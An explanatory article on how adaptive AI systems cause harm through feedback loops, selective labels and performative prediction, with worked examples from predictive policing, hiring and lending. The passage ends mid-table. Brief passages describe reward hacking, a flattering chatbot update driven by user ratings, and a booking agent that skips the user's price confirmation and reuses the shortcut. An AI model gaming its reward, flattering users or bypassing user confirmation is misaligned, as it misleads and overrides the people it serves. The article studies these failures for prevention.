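# Near-term harms from learning algorithms that adapt to their environment, and how designers can identify and prevent them

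## How adaptive systems learn, and why that creates distinct harms

An adaptive system is an AI system whose behaviour changes in response to data from the setting in which people use it. Spam filters, video recommenders, credit-scoring models and advertising systems often work this way, as do some newer assistants built on language models. Developers, or a procedure they have automated, keep adjusting an adaptive system after release based on what happens in use, whereas a model that engineers train once and leave alone keeps applying the same rule. These adjustments let a spam filter keep up with new kinds of spam, but they can also lead a system that passed its tests to treat one group of people worse than another, or to give unsafe advice, without anyone having chosen that result.

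### The learning cycle and its four forms

All adaptive systems share one cycle. The system acts, for example by recommending a video, refusing a loan or setting a price, and its environment responds. The environment is everything outside the system that it acts on and gets data from, including people, markets and other software. The system records part of that response and changes slightly as a result before it acts again. When a system's outputs affect the data it next learns from, the cycle forms a feedback loop. Much of the trouble starts because the record is incomplete. A video app can log that a viewer watched to the end, but it has no record of whether the viewer was glad of it afterwards.

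The slowest form is periodic retraining, in which a firm refits its model on new data and deploys the updated version. A bank that predicts which applicants will repay might do this every few months, adding its latest loans each time. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a white paper on public policy for learning systems, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) observe that many deployed products combine occasionally updated prediction models with hand-written decision rules. Although nobody designed these products as learning agents, they still go through the cycle over months of updates, with engineers doing manually what an algorithm does in other systems.

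A bandit algorithm works faster and on a smaller problem. It repeatedly chooses among options, receives only the chosen option's result, and shifts towards what worked. The name comes from a gambler looking for the best-paying slot machine. Suppose a news site has two headlines for one story, and after 1,000 showings each, headline A has 30 clicks and headline B has 45. The algorithm now gives most readers B but keeps showing A to a few, since A's low count may be bad luck. This is exploration, trying actions of uncertain value to learn their effects, and it leaves some people worse off (here, the readers who get the worse headline). Bandits do not model any effect of today's choice on tomorrow's visitor. Gilbert and colleagues argue that bandits therefore cannot plan a manipulation over many steps, though they can still drive up clicks in ways that serve nobody.

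Reinforcement learning does not have that limit. The system learns which actions to take from a numerical reward that follows them, usually with the aim of a high total over a long run of actions. The rule it uses to choose actions is its policy. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical app that plays one video after another. The action is the choice of the next video, the policy maps a person's viewing history to that choice, and the reward is total watch time. A video that adds little watch time itself can still score well if it brings the viewer back every evening, so training may favour videos that affect the viewer's habits. Watch time is a proxy reward, a measurable signal used in place of the benefit the designer wants. Reward hacking occurs when a system raises the measured reward in a way that does not serve the reward's purpose. Users' thumbs-up ratings of a chatbot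 can also act as a proxy reward, and OpenAI said they did in the flattering GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025.

In the fourth form, the model itself stays fixed. A language-model agent, a program in which a model carries out tasks by operating other software, can save notes on past tasks and add them to the model's input when a similar task comes up. For example, a travel-booking agent might note that the user accepted a hotel by the station, then look there first the next month. If it once completed a booking by skipping the step where the user confirms the price, and saved that as the method that worked, it may skip the step again. A developer who compares the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets) before and after will find them identical, even though the agent now behaves differently.

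### Why a test of a fixed model is not enough

Developers normally test a model before release, and for an adaptive system such a test falls short in three ways.

Testing a learning system before release covers one version, and users will later meet another. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) explains that a learning system's future behaviour depends on its current parameters, its stored data and its environment together, so a change in any one of them changes what the system does next. Two copies of one recommender, released in two countries, could be rather different products within a year. Because these factors interact, it is also hard to trace a failure to its cause.

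The system also influences its own data, whereas ordinary testing assumes that examples arrive regardless of what the model does. A hiring algorithm gets performance data only on people the firm hired, and a crime-prediction system gets reports mostly from streets where it sent patrols. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes voice assistants that work worse for non-native speakers. Those speakers stop using the product, so the new training data comes from native speakers, and the next version may work even worse for those who left.

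Pagan and colleagues also simulated a recommender with 1,000 users in two groups of almost equal size, one of which was less interested, on average, in the item on offer. Users who got no recommendation left, and newcomers replaced them. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had shrunk from 504 users to 89. A test on the remaining users would have revealed little of this, because the system served those who stayed. The result depends on the assumption that each newcomer joins a group with a probability equal to that group's current share of users, which the researchers chose to imitate people's preference for company like their own. The simulation therefore shows that a feedback loop can shrink a group in this way, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens on real platforms.

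Finally, people change their behaviour in response to the system. A loan applicant who learns what raises a credit score may open several credit lines, which improves the score without improving the applicant's ability to repay. Gilbert and colleagues describe a recommender for which a celebrity's face in a video's preview image at first predicts clicks well. Once the recommender favours such images, makers of poor videos add them too, and the correlation weakens. The model was accurate on its developers' test data, but its release helped cause a distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it now receives. A related term, performative effect, means the influence of a prediction on the outcome it predicts.

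Developers should not simply freeze their models, because continued learning can also correct errors. In another of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, the recommender initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A frozen model would have kept that error, but it fell to about zero as the recommender received accurate click data.

### Disparity, with a worked example

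A disparity is a measured difference between groups in errors, treatment or outcomes. Of the many measures researchers have proposed, two of the most common are the difference in selection rates and the difference in error rates. For example, a bank might receive 100 loan applications from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 60 | 30 |
| – of these, approved | 48 (80%) | 24 (80%) |
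| Applicants who would default | 40 | 70 |
| – of these, approved | 4 (10%) | 7 (10%) |
| All approved | 52 | 31 |

In both groups, the bank wrongly refuses 20% of applicants who would repay and wrongly approves 10% of those who would default, but it approves 52% of group A and only 31% of group B. The bank can't easily close this gap. To approve 52 of every 100 applicants in group B, it would have to approve 21 more people, of whom at most 6 would repay, and the error rates would no longer be equal.

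The conflict between equal error rates and equal selection rates is general. Write *p* for the share of a group that would repay, *t* for the approval rate among those people and *f* for the approval rate among the rest. The selection rate is *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). If *t* and *f* are the same in both groups, the selection rates differ by (*t* − *f*)(*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>), in this case 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The difference is zero only if the groups repay at the same rate or if the bank approves future defaulters as often as people who would repay, which would make its model useless. Otherwise, someone has to choose which rates to equalize. Equal error rates give people who would repay the same chance of approval in either group. The argument for equal selection rates is that earlier unfair treatment may have caused the gap in repayment, and this argument is somewhat stronger when the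 lender's own past decisions contributed to the gap.

The best-known real example concerns the error rates of COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recounts how the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Error rates can mislead, though, if the recorded outcome is a poor measure of what matters. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites a hospital algorithm that used healthcare costs as a proxy for medical need and so favoured white patients over Black patients. Checking its predictions only against costs could have missed the problem.

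Disparities are harder to measure in adaptive systems. The bank in the example cannot fill in the table from its books, because the 18 people it wrongly refused never had a loan to repay. A disparity that is small at release can also grow with each update, so measuring it once is not enough.

### How researchers have framed the problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave an early and influential account of accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design. It sorts five problems by origin. Harmful side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. Scalable supervision concerns an objective that is right but impractical to evaluate often. Unsafe exploration and distribution shift concern undesirable behaviour during learning. *A Summary of Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Sodhani, 2018) illustrates these problems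 with an office-cleaning robot. A robot rewarded for seeing no garbage switches off its camera, one that experiments with a wire brush ruins the floor, and one that has never encountered a pot plant throws it out. These examples make the ideas easy to grasp, but they include hardly any people, and none who adjust to the robot or stop coming to the office because of it.

Later work on reinforcement learning focused on that interaction. Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback, which a thermostat can illustrate. In control feedback, a fixed rule responds to the current state, as when the thermostat turns on the furnace because the room is cold. In behavioural feedback, the rule itself changes based on past results, as when a "smart" thermostat learns to heat more in winter. In exogenous feedback, the wider setting changes in response to the system. For example, residents dress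 differently and electricity use changes, which eventually alters the temperatures the thermostat measures. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) separates exogenous feedback from distribution shift because the first term directs attention to what caused the shift. A firm that finds its data drifting may simply retrain its model, but if its own product caused the drift, retraining can reinforce the cause.

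Pagan and colleagues divide the feedback loops in automated decisions about people more finely, by which component the decision alters. They identify five types, all of which can occur in lending.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward | People from a group with many refusals stop applying |
| Individual | A person's real characteristics | A loan, or its refusal, alters someone's actual ability to repay |
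| Feature | A person's recorded characteristics | Repayment raises the credit score and default lowers it |
| Model | The data for the next version | The bank gets repayment records only for loans it made |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A higher interest rate makes default more likely |

Sampling and model loops affect who is in the data, while feature and outcome loops affect how well the data measure people. The individual loop is harder to address because the data may accurately describe a person whom earlier decisions have already made worse off. It is also hard to distinguish from a feature loop in practice, and Pagan and colleagues criticize many papers for conflating the two. For example, a student may respond to an admissions rule by learning more or only by practising the test, and the exam score is the same either way.

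The 24 papers they reviewed included examples of every loop. Engineers often ask whether a loop is stable, meaning that it settles down, but a stable loop can still be unfair. In the simulation of departing users, the smaller group's share settled at 8.9%.

### What incident records can and cannot show

How common harms of this kind appear to be depends heavily on how incidents are defined and collected. The AI Incident Database is a nonprofit collection of reported harms and near misses. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database's numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026, and Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* gives 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. A monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, draws on news data and includes hazards, or potential dangers. It lists about 19,565 entries, more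 than ten times the AI Incident Database's total.

Hoffmann used the database to study how harm comes about, which is a better use for it. She derived six mechanisms, including attacks, misuse and failures of human oversight, from more than 200 incidents and then checked them on a random sample of 200. "AI failures", which include errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output, contributed to 89 of those. Many of her cases involve plain single-purpose software, so harm does not require an advanced model. But the six mechanisms do not distinguish systems that learn in use from systems that do not. COMPAS falls under AI failures. An Amazon recommender that showed more vaccine misinformation to people who had already interacted with it falls under "integration harm", which covers systems that work as intended in an unsuitable setting. How many of the 89 incidents involved adaptation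 is unknown, and outsiders seldom have the information to work it out.

Growth in the totals is also hard to interpret. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that a raw count combines the effects of how readily people report harm, how much the systems are used and how often each use causes harm. They searched the database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found two matching incidents for 2024, each a single case, and twelve for 2025, which together covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 instances of harm. Six of the twelve were individual cases and three were reports of safety tests, so nearly all of the estimated harm must come from the other three. Those were composite accounts, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Editorial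 choices also affect the totals. Atherton warns that a cluster of incidents from Kosovo in his 2026 batch partly reflects his own decision to search the local press there.

For adaptive systems, the most important bias in incident databases is against harms that accumulate over time. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that both databases it drew on define an incident as a single event, so these harms rarely appear. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, predicts that slow harms, such as growing dependency, will be under-counted for the same reason. If a lender's approvals for one group fall slightly with every retraining, there is no single event for a journalist to report. Each applicant learns of one refusal, and only someone with access to the lender's records across several versions of the model could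 find the trend.

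## Systems that see only the results of their own decisions

Lenders, employers and police forces learn outcomes only where they have lent, hired or patrolled. Researchers call the resulting records selective labels because earlier decisions determined which cases have a label, or recorded outcome. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives lending and hiring as examples and links them to predictive policing, the use of software to forecast where crime will occur.

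When a system sees outcomes only for the people it accepts, some of its mistakes go uncorrected. Suppose a bank lends only to applicants with at least a 70% chance of repaying, and its model gives people from one town a 60% chance when 80% of them would repay. The bank refuses them all, so its next training set contains no repayments from that town to raise the estimate. If the model had instead given them an 80% chance when only 60% would repay, the bank would have made the loans, recorded the defaults and lowered its estimate. Retraining therefore tends to correct estimates that are too high but not those that are too low.

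*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a general proof that if a lender keeps refitting its model only on accepted applicants, the model can end up arbitrarily far from the one it would have reached with everyone's outcomes. The proof holds even without performative effects. This is the worst case, and typical lenders may do much better.

A bank can leave refused applicants out of its training data, in which case an old error persists but need not grow. Policing is more difficult because a crime count does not distinguish unrecorded crime from no crime. The count rises in a patrolled area and stays the same in an unpatrolled one, and software that compares the two treats the difference as a difference in crime.

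### Two areas and one patrol

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out the consequences of this using an urn of coloured balls, a common device in probability theory. In their simplest model, one officer covers two areas, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each in B. Each day in the model has three steps.

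1. The force draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the area of that colour and returns the ball to the urn.
2. The officer discovers an incident with a probability equal to that area's true crime rate.
3. If the officer discovers one, the force adds another ball of the same colour. Otherwise the urn stays as it was.

The aim is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime. It is generous to assume that the officer has no prejudice and records crime at its true rate in whichever area is drawn from the urn.

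If the two areas have equal crime rates, the correct split is even, but the urn model does not converge to it. Ensign and colleagues show that A's long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution (a probability curve between 0 and 1) whose shape depends only on the starting balls. With one ball of each colour, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With 6 red balls and 4 black, the share averages 60% and is typically within about 15 percentage points of that. With 600 and 400, the average is still 60%, but the share is typically within about 1.5 points of it. Having more old records therefore makes the outcome more predictable but no more correct. If the force instead chose each day's area by tossing a fair coin, the records would come to reflect the equal rates.

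Unequal rates produce a different result. Let A's crime rate be 10% and B's 11%, so that B should get 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4%. If *x* is B's current share of the balls, the next ball added is black with probability

0.11*x* / (0.11*x* + 0.10(1 − *x*)).

At *x* = 50%, this gives the right answer, 52.4%. But at 52.4% it gives 54.8%, and at 60%, 62.3%. The formula gives more than *x* at every share strictly between 0% and 100%, so B's share tends to keep rising. B's higher crime rate counts twice, because it attracts more visits and then yields more incidents per visit. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually receives all the patrols, with probability 1.

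The drift toward B can be very slow, and the proof doesn't show how fast the system approaches the limit. In this version of the model, B's count grows roughly as A's count raised to the power 1.1, the ratio of the two rates. Starting from 100 records for each area, a typical run would need more than three trillion records before B got 90% of the patrols. When crime rates are this close, the more practical danger is that the starting records fix the split for as long as anyone uses the system, as in the equal-rate case. The drift matters in practice when the rates differ more, or when the system discards old records, which gives new ones more influence.

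### The Oakland simulations

Both conditions held in the researchers' test on data from Oakland, California. They took the data from *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), in which Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) examined PredPol, a commercial system then used in Los Angeles and other American cities. PredPol's method comes from the study of earthquakes. Each recorded crime raises the predicted crime rate for its area, as a tremor raises the risk of aftershocks, and the increase fades with time. PredPol uses the type, place and time of incidents, but not residents' race.

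Lum and Isaac ran a published version of the algorithm on Oakland's drug-crime records. According to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*, they had already found about 200 times as many recorded drug arrests in West Oakland and around International Boulevard as elsewhere in the city. For comparison, they estimated where drug users lived by combining a synthetic population with public health data. The algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. When they assumed that officers would find additional crime wherever the algorithm sent them, it recommended those places more and more. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* argues that this increase does not depend on the estimates of drug use, because even representative records become unrepresentative once patrols follow the algorithm.

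The Markup (2021), a news organisation that analysed PredPol's targeting, points out that the Oakland study did not use actual predictions made for a police force. Baumann cites its investigation as evidence that real PredPol forecasts disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods and largely avoided white ones. This observed disparity is stronger evidence than a simulation, but it does not show its cause. The skew could result from a feedback loop, from old records that were already skewed, or from differences in how much crime residents report.

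For their own test, Ensign and colleagues took the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents and started the urn with 609 balls for the first and 379 for the second, so the first area had 61.6% of the balls. Estimates of drug use implied 3.69 incidents a day in the first area and 2.82 in the second, which made the first area's correct share of patrols 3.69/6.51, or 56.7%. To imitate PredPol's limited memory, they gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn converged on sending every patrol to the first area.

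Real police records also include incidents that residents report, and those arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues therefore added reports from both areas every day, with the same weight as discovered incidents. The first area's share, *x*, settles where its share of new records equals its share of old ones:

*x* = 3.69(1 + *x*) / [3.69(1 + *x*) + 2.82(2 − *x*)].

In each bracket, one unit stands for residents' reports and the rest for what the patrol discovers. The solution is 59.9%. Adding reports to discovered incidents therefore reduces the error from 43 percentage points to about 3. This improvement depends on the assumption that people in both areas report crime at its true rate, which Ensign and colleagues suspect makes the result look too good.

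### Correcting the records, and when that fails

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding discovered incidents in proportion to how often police visit the area. If 90% of patrols go to A and 10% to B, police will discover nine times as many incidents in A as in B even when the crime rates are equal. So the force discards 90% of the incidents it discovers in A and 10% of those it discovers in B. In the urn, this means drawing a second ball after each discovery and adding the new record only if the second ball has the other colour.

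If *x* is A's share of patrols, and λ<sub>A</sub> and λ<sub>B</sub> are the two areas' crime rates, the chance of adding a record is *x* × λ<sub>A</sub> × (1 − *x*) for A and (1 − *x*) × λ<sub>B</sub> × *x* for B. Both contain the factor *x*(1 − *x*), so new records arrive in the ratio λ<sub>A</sub> to λ<sub>B</sub>, however patrols are currently split. To avoid discarding data, a police force can instead keep every record and weight it by the inverse of the area's patrol rate, as survey statisticians do when some people were more likely than others to enter the sample. Residents' reports need no such correction, because they do not depend on patrols.

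An outside team can apply this filter without access to a vendor's code, since it changes only the input. Ensign and colleagues tested it on the PredPol algorithm in 300 simulations of a year, retraining the algorithm each simulated day on the previous 180 days of incidents. The share of patrols varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct value without the filter, while with it the share still fluctuated a lot, but around the correct value.

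The filter corrects for how often officers visit an area, but not for what they do there. If two areas have equal crime, but officers search twice as many people per visit in A and so record twice as many incidents, the corrected urn will settle on sending two thirds of patrols to A, because it tracks the rate of recorded incidents rather than the rate of crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when recorded incidents don't track true crime, and that there is considerable evidence of such distortion. Their model also leaves out any deterrent effect of patrols and has only two areas. In a city with hundreds, some would get very few visits, and their forecasts would depend on a handful of heavily weighted records.

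### A less tidy picture in Baltimore

The urn model does not show whether software makes things worse than the method it replaces. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol with hot-spot policing, in which a force sends officers to the places where recorded crime is densest. The study simulated 300 days from the start of 2019, using real crime records from Baltimore. One version of hot-spot policing used the past month of records, and another used about a year of records, to match PredPol. The study tested each method in eight settings, which varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes included (all types or aggravated assault only) and whether the system received residents' reports as well as incidents that patrols detected.

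On average over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in five settings when measured by average police share, and in six when measured by police presence relative to crime. But officers became more unequally distributed across neighbourhoods over time in all eight settings under PredPol, compared with six under one-month hot-spot policing and three under the longer version. PredPol's results were also getting worse faster, and Semsar and colleagues warn that the ranking might change in a longer run.

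The racial direction of the drift depended on the data. When PredPol used aggravated assaults alone, patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods. When it used all crime records, patrols in most settings shifted towards White neighbourhoods, although Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most simulations. This differs from the Oakland result but is consistent with the urn model, which doesn't include race and adds to whatever lead an area has in the records. In some settings the racial gap narrowed for a while, because patrols were moving from one group's neighbourhoods towards the other's. The urn model's drift is also steady only when crime rates are fixed, whereas Baltimore's real crime pattern kept changing and sometimes drew patrols elsewhere.

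These results are simulated too, and some of the assumptions favour the software. Semsar and colleagues treat the city's recorded crimes as all the crime there was. If police had recorded more minor offences in one neighbourhood, heavy patrols there would look proportionate. Their model also assumes that crimes have the same 40% chance of being reported everywhere and that patrols do not deter anyone.

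### What the Los Angeles trial measured

The best field evidence comes from a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed the trial for racial differences. Each day, officers received a map with 20 target boxes, each 500 feet square, and patrolled them when they had time. An algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a crime analyst picked them on the others. The officers did not know whether the algorithm or the analyst had picked that day's boxes.

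Across the three divisions, Black people made up 41.0% of the arrests of Black, Latino and white people on analyst days and 40.6% on algorithm days. The figures for Latino people were 45.2% and 46.0%. Differences at least this large would arise by chance about 70% of the time if the source of the map had no effect on who was arrested. But arrests inside the boxes nearly doubled on algorithm days.

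| Division | Arrests in boxes, analyst days | Arrests in boxes, algorithm days | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, analyst days | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, algorithm days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 (adjusted for fewer days) | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the algorithm choosing places with more crime, and the number of arrests per reported crime supports this explanation. The racial comparison within the boxes is less informative because it rests on few arrests. In Southwest, Black people made up 71 of 102 arrests (70%) on analyst days and 158 of 208 (76%) on algorithm days. The gap could easily be due to chance, but it could also reflect a real difference.

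The trial tested a different claim, so it does not contradict the urn model. It compared an algorithm with analysts, so it would not reveal a bias they shared. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which mostly come from victims, whereas the Oakland simulations used drug crime, much of which comes to light only through police activity. Because algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random in the same divisions, any slow drift in the records would probably have affected both. Semsar and colleagues also note that the trial did not examine where police concentrate after an algorithm has been in use for a long time.

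Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion in much the same way, writing that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses data on arrests or on crimes that officers have discretion to pursue. They also have a conflict of interest, which they disclose in the published article, because two of the three researchers co-founded PredPol and are directors of it. Their numbers are public and the randomization is a strength, but independent replication would be more useful than another simulation.

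Relying on victims' reports can also skew predictions. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation by Akpinar and colleagues, based on Bogotá, Colombia, in which the software predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims reported less, regardless of how much crime occurred there. Such districts would probably receive too little protection.

### Hiring: real applicants, hypothetical decisions

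In hiring, one-sided data excludes people before they have had a chance to prove a forecast wrong. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) studied 88,666 applications to a large American firm for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés alone, so the firm could learn only about the remaining 5%.

The researchers trained a model on the applicants whom the firm interviewed in 2016 and 2017, to predict who would receive and accept an offer. They applied it to applications from January 2018 to April 2019, retraining it after every 100 applicants. It always selected the applicants with the highest predicted chance of receiving and accepting an offer. For comparison, the researchers built a bandit algorithm that started from the same predictions but added a bonus for applicants unlike those in its data, because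 interviewing them would provide more new information. Each method filled the same number of interview slots.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Retrained model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimate) |
| Bandit algorithm | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimate) |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of all applicants, but their share of the interviews under the retrained model was only about a third of that. The model was still a success by the firm's own measure, with an estimated hire rate three times that of the recruiters. From that figure alone, a manager could not have seen whom the model passed over, or that another method interviewed almost six times the share of Black and Hispanic applicants with a hire rate only five percentage points lower. The retrained model also selected more women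 than the recruiters did, so one-sided data does not disadvantage every under-represented group.

The applications, the applicants' backgrounds and the interview outcomes are real, but the two algorithms' decisions are hypothetical because the firm never used either algorithm. Li and colleagues therefore estimated the hire rates by giving more weight to interviewed applicants who resembled the ones an algorithm would have chosen. Such estimates fail if recruiters noticed something in the résumés that the data omit. The researchers could check this because the firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random. Applicants chosen by stricter recruiters did no better at interview than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters were not using information missing from the data.

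The study is also weaker evidence about feedback because the algorithms' decisions were hypothetical. The algorithms could learn only from people whom both they and the recruiters had selected, and the result is an average over 16 months, which gives no evidence that exclusion grew at each retraining. The study therefore supports the claim that retraining on one-sided data can leave a group out, but it doesn't demonstrate a runaway loop. Li and colleagues mention that companies commonly record everyone who got no interview as a failed candidate. This would bring hiring closer to the policing case, because each rejection would become evidence for the next. The researchers avoided the practice because it confuses the recruiter's decision with the applicant's quality.

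### Lending: filling in the missing repayments

Much of the research on lending loops uses simulations because nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid. In the lending test of *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), for example, applicants have a credit score from 1 to 10 that rises by one when they repay a loan and falls by one when they default. A refusal doesn't change the score, so an applicant with a low score can't improve it until someone lends to them. These rules make the trap easy to study, but they are the researchers' assumptions, and real credit scores also change with people's other debts and payments.

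Using real loan applications doesn't entirely solve the problem. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) uses more than 360,000 applications from new customers to CommBank, an Australian bank. The researchers could observe default only among applicants who got a loan, so they trained a model of default on those people and used it in their experiment. If refused applicants differ from funded ones in ways the application form does not capture, the model will be wrong about the refused applicants, who are the people of interest.

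One lender collected the missing outcomes by approving every application for three weeks. *Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2023) describes the experiment, run on an online lending platform that normally approved about 37% of first applications. The researchers could observe repayment by people the platform would usually have refused, and could test a model against actual outcomes for the whole pool. They concluded that approved loans alone make an unrepresentative training set. The experiment measured the gap between approved borrowers and all applicants only once, so it does not show whether the gap widens as the model is retrained.

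## Predictions that change the outcomes they predict

A lender with repayment records for every applicant could still train a misleading model, because its own predictions help to determine who repays. If the lender rates an applicant as risky and charges a higher interest rate, the larger payments make default more likely, so the prediction is self-fulfilling. Such performative effects can also make a prediction self-defeating, as when a navigation app forecasts a clear road and drivers crowd onto it. In both cases, developers who retrain the model use data that its earlier predictions helped to produce.

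### When retraining settles

The usual response to changing data is to retrain. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when repeated retraining comes to rest, using a framework they first presented in 2020. They write θ for a model's parameters and *D*(θ) for the data that people generate while that model is in use. Each retraining minimizes the loss, a numerical measure of error, on the data from the version before:

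θ<sub>t+1</sub> = the θ with the lowest average loss on *D*(θ<sub>t</sub>).

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/*L*.

Here ε measures the model's influence on the data. If the parameters change by some amount, the data shift by at most ε times that amount. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss rises around its minimum, and *L* limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change. For a model that predicts a single number, with squared error as the loss, γ and *L* are equal and the condition is ε < 1, so raising the prediction by one unit must move the average outcome by less than one unit. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most ε*L*/γ. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds remove 99.9% of the distance.

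Without such a limit, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example that fits the navigation app. The forecast runs from 0 (clear) to 1 (jammed). Drivers stay away if the app forecasts 0.5 or more, which leaves the road clear, but they come and jam it if the forecast is lower. An app that retrains on only the latest day will alternate between forecasting 1 and 0, and be completely wrong every day. No forecast is stable, and the best available, 0.5, is always off by 0.5.

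### A stable model need not be a good one

Even if retraining settles on a stable model, that model may have more error than necessary. The following loan example adapts a biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues. Suppose 62% of a high-risk group and 38% of a low-risk group would default if predictions had no effect, and each percentage point by which a prediction departs from 50% moves the actual default rate a quarter of a point in the same direction. Let μ be the original departure from 50% (12 points) and ε the strength of the predictions' influence (0.25). The stable model's predictions depart from 50% by μ/(1 − ε), or 16 points, while those of the model with the lowest squared error depart by μ/(1 − 2ε), or 24 points.

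| Model | Predicted default, high-risk group | Actual default, high-risk group | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 66% | 66% | 0.2244 |
| Lowest error | 74% | 68% | 0.2212 |

The lowest-error model exaggerates the difference in risk between borrowers, which causes more high-risk borrowers and fewer low-risk borrowers to default. This makes both groups easier to predict. The stable model's predictions match what happens, but the predictions themselves cause 4 of the 66 points. Perdomo and colleagues call the lowest-error model "performatively optimal", though it is optimal only in prediction error, and high-risk borrowers would be better off without either model.

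The gap between the two models shrinks as ε does, so it matters little when influence is weak. When influence is strong, the gap is not guaranteed to be small. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites earlier work showing that, in the worst case, the stable solution can have the highest error of any solution.

The older guarantees exclude many decisions in medicine and education because those decisions depend on a cutoff. Schools in Wisconsin, for example, give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. A tiny change in the prediction can determine whether a student gets help, so the likelihood of graduating jumps at the cutoff. When predictions strongly influence outcomes, a single stable model may not exist, or finding it may be computationally infeasible.

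Farina and Perdomo's solution is to keep the successive versions of a model and pick one at random for each prediction. For a broad class of learning algorithms, they prove that this mixture becomes stable however people respond, meaning that no single replacement model would have had a lower average error on the data the mixture produced. In the road example, an app that retrains on all past days, not just the latest, makes forecasts that approach 0.5. The drawback is that two people with identical records may get different predictions.

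### A signal that survives the loop

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about strong influence. He assumes that part of every outcome does not depend on the model. For instance, the time people spend watching a video depends partly on the video's quality and partly on the platform's prediction, because the platform displays videos with high predicted watch time more prominently. The average outcome is α*f*∗ + β*f*, where *f* is the current prediction, *f*∗ is the model-independent signal, α is that signal's strength and β is the model's influence.

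Hardt adds a penalty on large predictions. Training minimizes (prediction − outcome)² + δ × prediction², and setting the derivative to zero gives the average outcome divided by 1 + δ. So the recursion is

next prediction = (α*f*∗ + β*f*) / (1 + δ).

Take a video whose quality alone earns one minute of watch time, so α*f*∗ = 1, and start from a prediction of zero.

| Retrainings | β = 0.9, no penalty | β = 1.2, no penalty | β = 1.2, δ = 0.5 |
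|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 2.20 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 4.10 | 7.44 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 25.96 | 2.98 |
| 20 | 8.78 | 186.69 | 3.29 |
| Limit | 10 | none | 3.33 |

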